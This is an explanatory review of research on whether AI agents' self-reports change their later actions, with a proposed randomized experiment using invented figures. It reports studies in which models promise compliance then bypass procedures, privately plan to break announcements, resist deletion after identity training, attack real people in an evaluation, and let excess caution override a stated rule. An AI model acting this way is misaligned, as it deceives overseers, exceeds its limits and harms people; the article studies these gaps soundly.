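# Do language model agents' self-reports change what they do next?

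## What a self-report is and how it could change later behaviour

In research on language models, a self-report is any statement a model makes about its own tendencies, reasons, past actions or intentions. Many models now work as agents that read files, send messages and run code with little supervision. When an agent makes a mistake, the person overseeing it often asks why it happened and what the agent will do differently. The answer may correctly describe what caused the mistake, and it may change what the agent does next, but it can do either without the other.

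An agent that sorts a company's incoming messages might mark a supplier's payment reminder as an attack, then do the same to a colleague's calendar invitation. If the operator points out both errors, the agent might write, "I tend to assume threats; I will look for evidence first." In this self-report, the agent diagnoses its past behaviour and makes a promise about its future behaviour. The operator wants to know whether the diagnosis is right and whether the self-report will affect how the agent handles the next message.

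### From next tokens to actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses its context, the text it can read at that point, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In symbols, each next token x is drawn from a distribution p_θ(x | c), where c is the context and θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training. Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. Those tokens also become part of the context, so the answer depends on them.

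A language model keeps nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer, so whatever a second call needs from the first has to be in the second prompt. Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because software resends the earlier turns.

The same textbook defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, runs the tools the model requests, adds the results to the context and repeats the cycle until the task ends. It may also keep a memory, which is information stored outside the model that the harness can copy into a later context. In the sorter's case, the harness supplies a message, the model writes its reasoning and requests a lookup of the sender's address, the harness returns the result, and the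 model writes "attack" or "harmless". That verdict sets off an action in the world, but the model produces the verdict the same way it produced the confession, one token at a time from the context. A self-report in the context could therefore affect the action.

### Three routes to a later action

In the expression p_θ(x | c), an earlier sentence can affect the output x only through the context c or the weights θ. The sentence can be in a later context because it stayed there or because it was retrieved from storage, so there are three routes in all. These match the three memory designs that van Duijn and colleagues list for agents: long context windows, explicit memory and finetuning.

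In the simplest case, the self-report stays in the context. If the sorter moves on to the next message in the same session, its self-report is still part of the input, and the probabilities for the next verdict depend on it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its model, Claude, is stateless, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but the model still reads it.) Text in the context can strongly affect the next action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had an open-weight OpenAI model navigate a small grid world, transplanted its reasoning from one decision into another, and forced it to pick a direction. Its picks followed the transplanted reasoning. The sorter's general remark about assuming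 threats may well have a weaker effect, because it is much less closely tied to a specific action than reasoning about which way to step.

A self-report can also affect later behaviour through storage, though this route is less direct. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets Claude write notes to files that persist between sessions, and the interface adds an instruction to look through those files before doing anything else. The sorter could save its sentence in one of them. The sentence can affect what the agent does next week only if the application keeps the file and makes it available again, and the agent opens it. The sentence is then back in the context and works as it would have in the original session. Reflexion, an early agent design that stores written reflections on failures, relies on this route. Compaction is a less predictable variant, in which software replaces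 a long conversation with what Anthropic calls a "high-fidelity summary". The summary might keep the sorter's resolution, leave it out, or shorten it to "careful about threats", which could push the agent in the wrong direction.

Self-reports can also change later behaviour through training, without appearing in the model's context. A developer can collect self-reports and finetune the model on them, which adjusts the weights so that similar text becomes more probable. Some evidence suggests that this can affect more than what the model says about itself, even when the training examples contain no actions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on statements about what they are, such as being identical with their own parameters, and kept preferences, intentions and actions out of the data. Models trained to identify with their parameters then rejected proposals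 to delete them more often than the untrained versions did, by 45 percentage points. However, the training statements were about identity, which is different from a bias such as the sorter's.

### When no route is open

Suppose the operator closes the session, the harness saves nothing, and nobody trains on the transcript. The next morning a fresh session starts with the usual instructions. The weights and the context are the same as if the agent had never confessed, so the confession cannot change the probabilities of its verdicts. If the sorter does better that morning, the cause is chance in the sampling, easier messages, or an operator who read the confession and rewrote the instructions. In the last case the confession did have an effect, but only because a person put new text into the context.

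A tester who relies on this argument has to make sure the deletion is complete. Deleting only the sentence that contains the report may leave a paraphrase in a memory file or summary. It also leaves everything the agent wrote afterwards, including its later verdicts, which the report may have influenced.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, provides a real case in which self-reports had no way to affect later behaviour. Lee showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained the stem "stereotyp-", which referred to the model's own reasoning in the passages Lee read. Yet when DeepSeek V4 saw the answers without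 any framing, it matched only 23% correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88%.

Every session began with an empty context, so an explanation the model gave in one session could not affect another, and Lee explicitly declines to conclude that the model failed to learn. The figures support only the narrower claim that a fluent account of a bias is not evidence of good judgement. Lee suggests a better test, which is to present the answers again in a new order after the reveal, within the same session. This test would need new texts, because the reveal puts the correct ages into the context and the model could simply copy them.

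### Cause by intervention

Where a route is open, the question becomes whether the report makes a difference along it. The standard way to define this is by intervention, a deliberate change to one element with everything else held fixed. A report R causes a change in a later action A if swapping R for something else changes the probabilities of A:

P(A | c, do(R = r)) ≠ P(A | c, do(R = r′))

Here c is the rest of the context, r is the report, and r′ is its replacement, which may be empty. The term "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than one the agent produced. Because the model samples its tokens, one run with the report and one without it prove little, so the experimenter has to compare rates over many runs. For the sorter, the relevant rate is the share of harmless messages it flags.

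An agent's improvement after a self-report does not show that the report caused it. The sorter confessed because the operator corrected it, and that correction, which is also in the context, might have led to the better verdicts by itself. Deleting the confession but keeping the correction separates their effects. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness, because a more capable model may write better self-reports and also make fewer errors without the reports affecting the errors.

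### Faithful reports and effective reports

A self-report is faithful if it names the factors that drove the behaviour it describes, and effective if its presence changes later behaviour. To test faithfulness, the tester changes the supposed cause, for instance by rewording an alarming message, and checks whether the verdict changes. To test effectiveness, the tester changes the report and checks whether later behaviour changes. The sorter's sentence could be faithful, effective, both or neither.

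| | Effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The agent did presume threats. With the sentence in its context it checks senders first, and false alarms fall. | The agent did presume threats. It writes the sentence and flags as many harmless messages as before. |
| **Not faithful** | The agent was in fact flagging every message that contained a link. The sentence still leads it to check senders, and false alarms fall. | The agent was in fact flagging every message that contained a link. It writes the sentence and goes on flagging links. |

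A self-report can be effective in this sense without being helpful. For example, a sorter may take its own resolution too far and start to let real attacks through.

Okcu and colleagues describe something close to the faithful but ineffective case. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. The resemblance is only partial, because the report was about the grid rather than the model's own reasons, and because the researchers obtained it through a separate query, so it was never in the context from which the model chose. The three cases illustrate that a model can have the right information available and still act against it.

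A false report can change later behaviour, as in the lower left cell, because the model's output probabilities, p_θ(x | c), depend only on its weights θ and the context c. For a given context, they are the same whether or not a sentence in it is true, and whoever wrote it. Anthropic's documentation tells developers that they can supply invented earlier turns in Claude's name. If an operator plants "I tend to assume threats" in the sorter's history, the next verdict has the same probabilities as if the sorter had written those words in the same place. A model may have learned to discount claims that clash with other evidence in the context, but it cannot discount a claim because of past events that the context does not show.

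People respond to false information about themselves too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Valins and Ray in which people afraid of snakes heard sounds they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when pictures of snakes appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless. Producing an explanation may also have effects, whether or not the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

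### The human precedent for rationalisation

Nisbett and Wilson's article is also the main source of the worry that self-reports are rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons for behaviour that had another cause. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes what, and are right when the theory fits. Later work has narrowed that conclusion. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical critique from 2025, objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision process, not whether they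 can introspect on the process itself. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then say how much each feature had mattered. Their answers correlated with the weights that a statistical model inferred from the choices, at 0.57 to 0.86 on average across three studies, and people described their own choices better than observers who had seen all of them. Human self-reports can therefore be quite good for some kinds of decision, but the stocking study is a reason to check them case by case.

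*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) extends this worry to language models, but warns against treating them as human. There is evidence that models, too, answer from a general theory. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' behaviour in nine evaluations with each model's predictions of its own rates. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when models were shown the exact test items, but the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. A report based on a general theory can still be faithful where the theory fits. However, it would not count as introspection by the criterion in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires a relevant causal connection between the model's internal states and what the report says. For example, "I tend to assume threats" may be what almost any assistant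 would write after two false alarms, whether or not it is true of the one writing it.

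## Comparing what agents say with what they later do

The simplest test of a self-report is to compare it with the agent's later actions. This requires only the statement and a record of what the agent did, not access to the model's weights. The comparison shows how often, and under what conditions, an agent's statements fail to match its behaviour. It cannot show why they match or differ, so it cannot establish whether a report is faithful or affects what the agent does.

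### Computing the say-do gap

The tester first has to get a statement that a later action could contradict. The sorter's "I will look for evidence first" is too vague, because almost anything could count as evidence. "I will look up the sender's address before I mark a message as an attack" is better, because the tester can check whether the sorter made the lookup before each attack verdict. The tester then compares the statement with a record that the agent does not write, such as the harness's log of tool calls, because the agent's own summary of its work is another self-report.

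The say-do gap is the share of cases in which the action contradicts the statement:

say-do gap = (cases where the agent promised s and broke the promise) / (cases where the agent promised s and could have kept or broken it)

The measured gap depends on which cases are counted. Messages that the sorter marks as harmless do not test its promise about attack verdicts, so including them would make the gap look smaller. *Lumen-bench* (2026) measures a related mismatch, in which a model objects to a harmful request in words but makes the harmful tool call anyway. This happened in 8.57% of 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call, according to the benchmark's judge. Llama-4-Scout did this in 137 cases, which is 50% of its cases with a substantive call but 59% of those in which it acted harmfully. Three other models made no substantive calls, so their gap was undefined rather than zero.

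### Explicit tags and free text

A tester who misreads the agent's statement will find contradictions that aren't there. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how large this error can be, using a poker simulator in which language models played every seat and returned each move in a machine-readable format. In one condition, the prompt told the model to reason step by step, write its conclusion on a line starting with "DECISION", and then give its move.

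Wang compared the conclusions with the moves in two ways. In the first, a simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the conclusion. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5's move contradicted its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions. When Wang instead read the conclusion from the explicit tag, the rate fell to 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program, because players consider several moves as they reason and often don't choose the last one they mention. The program also found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's responses, while the tag was readable in 95%.

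DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, produced a readable tag in only 62% of its responses, and its 1.4% inconsistency rate covers only those. For every model, the tag and the move are almost next to each other in the same response, so Haiku's 0.7% rate shows only that it can carry a decision from one line to the next. The sorter has to keep its promise over many later messages, which is much harder.

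### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

Wang also tested whether the conclusions followed from the reasoning. Another prompt required four labelled lines: the model's equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the call as a share of the pot after calling), the rule, and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, giving as its reason that its hand had only "marginal strength".

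Wang could fully analyse 653 of Haiku's errors, which were judged against a reference move computed from simulated hands. In 218 of them, a third, Haiku's inputs were roughly right and its rule was right, but its decision did not follow from them. The others came from bad estimates or close calls. All but one of the 218 misapplications erred toward caution. Misapplications made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

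Wang argues that Haiku's caution overrode the rule, because arithmetic mistakes would have gone in both directions. This inference is weaker than it looks, because raising is the most aggressive move, so any departure from a call to raise counts as cautious. But other evidence supports Wang's reading. Haiku's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so most of these decisions were not close. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about weak-looking hands, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

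That instruction came from outside the model, and it worked where the model's own correct statement of the rule had not. In a separate comparison, having the rule in the prompt also made little difference: Haiku matched the reference move in 54.6% of decisions with the rule and 53.1% with no guidance. The sorter could similarly restate its new policy before every message and still abandon it when a subject line was alarming. A direct command from an operator might change an agent's behavior more than a better self-report would.

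The same problem appears in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock over 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, came and went. The agents had to write a rationale with every weekly order, so the researchers could grade the diagnosis separately from the action. The models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But in scenarios with persistent problems, 34–43% of the weeks of trouble that the agents had diagnosed correctly still ended with the importer out of stock. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

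This rate only roughly measures failure to act. As Deb and Krishnan point out, the weeks bad enough to notice are also the hardest to get through. Even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent that diagnoses a problem correctly may still be unable to prevent that week's shortage. The rate also doesn't measure overreaction. Two of the models ran out of stock least often in diagnosed weeks, yet they did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that used no warning signs. Judging by their records, they probably spent more on protection than it was worth. Similarly, a tester who checks only whether the sorter stops raising false alarms could reward an agent that lets everything through.

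### General traits and specific intentions

The statements so far have been about particular decisions, but a tester could instead ask about general tendencies, for example with a personality questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 11 models. The general questionnaire measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad human personality traits, with items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The specific one asked about intentions and attitudes towards the task, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game.

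The models then did four tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy (here, giving in to a majority), honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and system prompts and correlated its answers with its behaviour across them. The correlation shows whether a model takes fewer risks under the combinations where it reports more caution. It doesn't measure the say-do gap, because the model could still take more risks than it reports under all of them.

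On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best correlations between trait scores and behaviour were only 0.06 to 0.07, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Specific questions did much better, with an average correlation of 0.40, though individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For people, the researchers cite correlations with behaviour of about 0.47 for intentions and rarely above 0.20 for broad traits.

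*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether the trait questionnaire might match behaviour poorly because it was designed for people. It used 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or elaborating without being asked. Only the verbosity factor matched behaviour. Asking about the right kinds of behaviour is apparently not enough if the questions remain general. "I tend to assume threats" is general in this way, so the sorter's promise to look up senders is a better thing to test.

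### Same conversation or separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues also moved the specific questionnaire into a separate conversation, so that the model could not see its answers when it did the task. The table shows the correlations before and after this change.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
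| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped responses in the settings where it reported a stronger intention to avoid them.

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. The models' answers were fairly consistent between the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour was not (−0.02), so having the questionnaire in the context had changed what they did. The questions alone, rather than the models' answers, could have produced this change, because the separate conversation removed both, and the researchers observe that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it.

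The better arrangement depends on what the tester wants to know. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for predicting how a model will behave in deployment, where it usually won't have a questionnaire in its context. In their data, such predictions would have worked for few models, since only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. An operator who wants to know whether a self-report changes the agent's next action needs both in the same context, because a promise cannot affect a separate conversation unless something stores it.

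### Why the gap can be 3% or 100%

Even for explicit promises, published results vary widely. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports one of the largest gaps between what models agree to do and what they do. Shin asked models to follow a procedure, such as opening each of a set of files individually without scripts or helper agents, and checked the tool-call logs. Under default instructions, six models did not follow the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it each time.

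Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, found much smaller gaps. They first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented a workplace scenario with several options, pushed back on the agent's choice, and recorded its final decision. After promising to comply, Gemma4-31B broke policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%.

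Several things could explain the difference. Shin's models could skip dozens of steps by breaking their promise, while an agent choosing from a list does no extra work by picking the compliant option. Shin's other results suggest that this difference in effort matters a great deal. Without the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0% to 75%, and on tasks that involved keeping an audit trail it was 97%. Shin also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, while Kang and colleagues tested models from 2026. Finally, Shin counted tool calls, but Kang and colleagues had another model judge which option the agent endorsed in its text. Because the studies differ in all these ways, their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

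Shin's "compliance gap" is also calculated differently from the say-do gap. It is the percentage of sessions in which the model agrees minus the percentage in which it complies. The two measures are equal when a model always agrees, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but otherwise the compliance gap can be misleading. If an agent made a promise in half of its sessions and complied only in the other half, the compliance gap would be zero even though the agent had broken every promise.

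Kang and colleagues found that every model expressed strong or absolute commitment in 100% of runs, in all conditions, so each model's say-do gap was the rate at which it broke policy. An operator could not have used these commitments to tell good runs from bad ones, and would have approved every model by relying on them. The researchers suggest that a more specific question might have drawn more varied answers, but they did not test one.

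In a small experiment on self-descriptions, they also ran each model with and without a file that described the agent as committed to rules and gave it three "memories" of resisting pressure. Gemma's compliance was 5.8 percentage points higher with the file, but the other two models showed no significant difference. Since the researchers controlled whether the file was present, this is evidence that it caused Gemma's improvement. It is less clear that the memories caused it, because the file also included plain instructions to follow policy. Gemma's stated commitment was already at the top of the scale without the file, so asking Gemma about its commitment would not have revealed the change.

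Shin's paper, which has a single author, also presents two theorems that need scrutiny. One concludes that a gap is inevitable if training rewards a model's text without observing its behaviour. Whatever the merits of the proof, that premise does not describe agents whose training rewards the results of their tool calls. The other concludes that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory:

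I(B; g(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

Here B is the model's behaviour, Y is its text, g(Y) is anything an observer works out from the text, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that an observer cannot extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains, but the text may still contain some. Shin planted errors in the files to check whether the models had done the work, and a reply that overlooks those errors is some evidence that the model skipped part of it. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of 15 compliant sessions, which shows that the task is hard but not that it is impossible. The advice to check the logs is sound even if the text contains some evidence.

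### Planned deviation and failed follow-through

An agent can break its word because it never intended to keep it, or because something changed later. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases by having agents write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. In one of their six games, the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order an expensive meal. An agent that announces a cheap order could fit any of four patterns.

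| Private plan | Announcement | Action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | The agent kept its word |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned deviation |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Failed follow-through |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | The agent planned to deviate but kept its word |

In some games, models very often planned to break their announcements. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, and in over 90% of these cases its private plan had already described the deviation. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, it had planned the deviation in only 4.5% of the cases where it broke an announcement, and in 27.9% of all cases it announced its plan honestly and then did something else. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke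 61.9% of them in another.

Some broken announcements were unselfish. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing expensive orders and then choosing cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. Breaking an announcement can also be reasonable. The agents saw everyone's announcements before they acted, and an agent that learns someone else will volunteer has a good reason to change its mind. A tester should therefore check what the agent learned between its announcement and its action.

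If the sorter had already written in its private reasoning that it would keep flagging anything suspicious, its promise to the operator was never a guide to its behaviour. If it repeated the promise in its reasoning and then flagged a message without a lookup, the tester should look for what happened in between to change its behaviour. But private plans are also text that the model generates, so Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported premeditation, not verified intent. A plan that matches the action shows that the deviation was predictable from earlier text, but does not show that the plan caused it.

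### Judgements that do not guide conduct

An agent can also act against a judgement it gives when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI (2026), reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations and asked the model directly about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it stated that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

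Two of the model's own accounts conflicted here, but it did not break a promise, because it had not agreed to hold back. While carrying out the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. When asked directly, it judged differently. An agent's answer to such a question shows that it can recognise the harm, but it may never reach the same conclusion during the task. Likewise, the sorter might agree when asked that a calendar invitation is harmless, and still flag the next one while working through a busy queue.

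### Apologies and what they predict

An apology is closer to the sorter's confession than any of these statements are, because the agent makes it after something has gone wrong. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if they cooperate, but each can do better by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had supposedly ended and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. They then asked both copies for their next move in a separate prompt that contained the apologies, messages and stated reasons.

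After defecting against a cooperating opponent, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. When only the opponent had defected, Claude cooperated less often with an apology (48%) than without one (68%). Mistral Large 3 also cooperated less often with an apology (49%) than without one (94%) after both players had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they defected, so there were too few cases without an apology to compare.

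The reason a model gave for apologizing did not reliably predict whether cooperation followed. When the models defected against a cooperator and said they wanted to repair trust, both copies cooperated in the next round about 74% of the time for Claude but only 23% for Mistral. In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. Claude did this in 14 of 30 cases after its own defection, but went on to cooperate in only five of those 14.

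The models chose when to apologise, so the cases with an apology may have differed in other ways from the cases without one. Those differences, rather than the apologies, could explain why Claude cooperated more after apologising and Mistral cooperated less. For example, most of the prompts included an invented earlier round, which had a large effect on how often Claude apologised. After its own defection, Claude apologised in about 70% of cases if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23% if only Claude had. The prompt for the next move contained the same history, which could also have influenced whether Claude cooperated.

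A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the two histories are equally common and that apologies have no effect at all. Suppose also that Claude cooperates in 90% of cases with the first history and 30% with the second. Its cooperation rates would then be:

with an apology: (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.23) ≈ 0.75

without an apology: (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.30) / (0.30 + 0.77) ≈ 0.47

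The difference is about as large as the one that Ufeoshi and colleagues observed, even though the apologies do nothing in this example. The calculation shows that the real result is compatible with an apology that has no effect, but it does not show that history explains the result, because the cooperation rates of 90% and 30% are invented. The other player's apology and message were also in the prompt, which further complicates the comparison. For these reasons, Ufeoshi and colleagues treat their figures as associations and not as effects of apologising. To measure an effect, an experimenter would have to randomly assign which cases contain an apology, so that the history could no longer influence both the apology and the next move.

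## Designing an experiment that isolates the effect of a self-report

Random assignment, which the apology study lacked, is easy to arrange with language model agents because software can copy an agent's context, change one passage and run every version from the same starting point.

### Assigning cases to five arms

Suppose the operator has just corrected the sorter's two false alarms, the payment reminder and the calendar invitation. The tester asks the sorter for its self-report and saves the text. The tester then randomly chooses whether to keep the report in the context, delete it, or replace it with another text.

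The tester prepares five versions of the context, one for each arm of the experiment. All five include the operator's correction and differ only in what follows it.

| Arm | Text after the operator's correction |
|---|---|
| No report | None |
| Own report | "I tend to assume threats; I will look up the sender before I call a message an attack." |
| Placebo text | "I tend to write long summaries; I will cut each one to two lines before I file it." |
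| Outside instruction | From the operator: "You tend to assume threats; look up the sender before you call a message an attack." |
| Opposite report | "I tend to overlook threats; I will look up the sender before I call a message harmless." |

The tester then collects 1,000 harmless and 1,000 hostile messages and randomly divides them among the arms, so that each arm gets 200 of each kind. Each message goes to a fresh copy of its arm's context, so one verdict cannot influence the next. The messages must be new to the sorter. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points out that telling a model its answer to a two-way question was wrong reveals the correct answer, and the operator has already done this for the first two messages.

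Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggested that asking a question can change behaviour by itself, so the tester should either remove the question that prompted the report from every arm or keep it in every arm. If the question is kept, the answer in arms without a report should be just "Understood".

### What each comparison identifies

The difference between the own-report and no-report arms is the total effect of having the report in the context. An unrelated sentence in the same place might produce some of that effect, so the tester needs the placebo arm to find out how much comes from the report's content.

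The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, had small models repair programs that had failed their tests. Showing a model with 1.5 billion parameters its failed program and the test output seemed to raise its success rate by 12.2 percentage points compared with no second attempt. But it lowered the rate by 6.1 points compared with allowing the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. The test output also added nothing measurable over just saying the program was wrong. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) got a different result in a similar test, where providing facts from running the code led to a net 15 more repaired programs than providing generic advice. That difference reversed in a small separate sample, so a tester can't use either study to predict how another agent will respond.

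A good placebo resembles the report in every way except that it isn't relevant to the task. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that could read a reflection on an earlier attempt. For the placebo, it swapped reflections between problems, keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The trained model scored 73.3% on a mathematics competition when the reflections matched the problems, 66.5% when they did not, and 65.8% with no reflections. The competition has only 30 problems, but a simulated shopping task showed the same pattern (64.7%, 55.8% and 54.2%). Because the reflections affected the model through training, these scores are weak evidence about the effect of a report in the context, but the same method can be used to build a placebo for one.

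Generic advice to verify each step scored 67.8%, slightly more than no reflection. "I will be more careful" is therefore a poor placebo for the sorter, because it may be a weak version of the treatment. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that even some meaningless filler shifts a model into a different mode of behaviour. Using two different placebos helps to detect such effects. The second could invite introspection without guiding action, like the sham prompt in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025), which told simulated people to describe their reactions to events without looking for solutions.

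The outside instruction tests whether it matters that the words are the agent's own. But moving a sentence into the operator's turn also changes its position and pronouns, so the comparison tests all these changes together. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own turn or in the user's message. Across 14 models, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own turn. Tsui attributes this to conversational role and not to authorship, because the design could not separate role from position.

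Many models may not recognise their own writing. When *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written the previous message, only seven recognised their own. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models' next words were more predictable after text they had generated than after text from other models. A tester who writes the placebo and the opposite report by hand may therefore introduce an unwanted difference between those texts and the sorter's own report. Asking the sorter to write those texts too avoids this difference.

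The opposite report tests whether behaviour follows the meaning of the words. A report that mentions threats might affect the sorter merely because it contains the word "threats". Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, similarly found that six small models became more likely to write a tool call after seeing a record that the call had failed. The presence of the call's wording accounted for 83% of this effect. The two opposing reports share most of their vocabulary, so a large difference in behaviour between them is hard to explain by wording alone.

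The direction of an effect is also worth checking because it can depend on the surrounding prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's earlier answer to "Yes" or "No" and measured how this shifted its answer to another question about the same thing. One Qwen model's second answer moved in the same direction as its first for 12% of question pairs when the prompt cast the model as a survey respondent, and for 81% when the prompt cast it as an assistant. The tester should therefore keep the sorter's normal system prompt.

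### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gives the following results (the numbers are invented). A detection is a hostile message that the sorter marks as an attack, and a false alarm is a harmless message that it marks as an attack.

| Arm | False alarms | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 40% | 90% |
| Own report | 22% | 78% |
| Placebo text | 37% | 89% |
| Outside instruction | 23% | 79% |
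| Opposite report | 52% | 94% |

For two arms with false alarm rates p₁ and p₂ and n harmless messages each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the total effect, this is:

(0.22 − 0.40) ± 1.96 × √[(0.22 × 0.78)/200 + (0.40 × 0.60)/200] = −0.18 ± 0.09

| Comparison | What it identifies | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
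| Own report minus no report | Total effect | −18 | −27 to −9 |
| Own report minus placebo | Effect of content | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Own report minus outside instruction | Effect of self-authorship | −1 | −9 to +7 |
| Opposite report minus no report | Direction | +12 | +2 to +22 |

The report reduced false alarms, and most of the reduction came from its content. The opposite report raised them, which suggests that the sorter responded to what the sentences meant. The effect of authorship is much less certain. The difference was only one point, but the interval extends about eight points either way, so the sorter's own words could have worked noticeably better or worse than the operator's. The tester would need about 1,160 harmless messages per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, such as 22% versus 27%.

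The tester should choose these comparisons before seeing the data. Making four comparisons raises the probability that at least one result looks striking by chance. A standard adjustment such as Holm's compensates for this, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it automatically.

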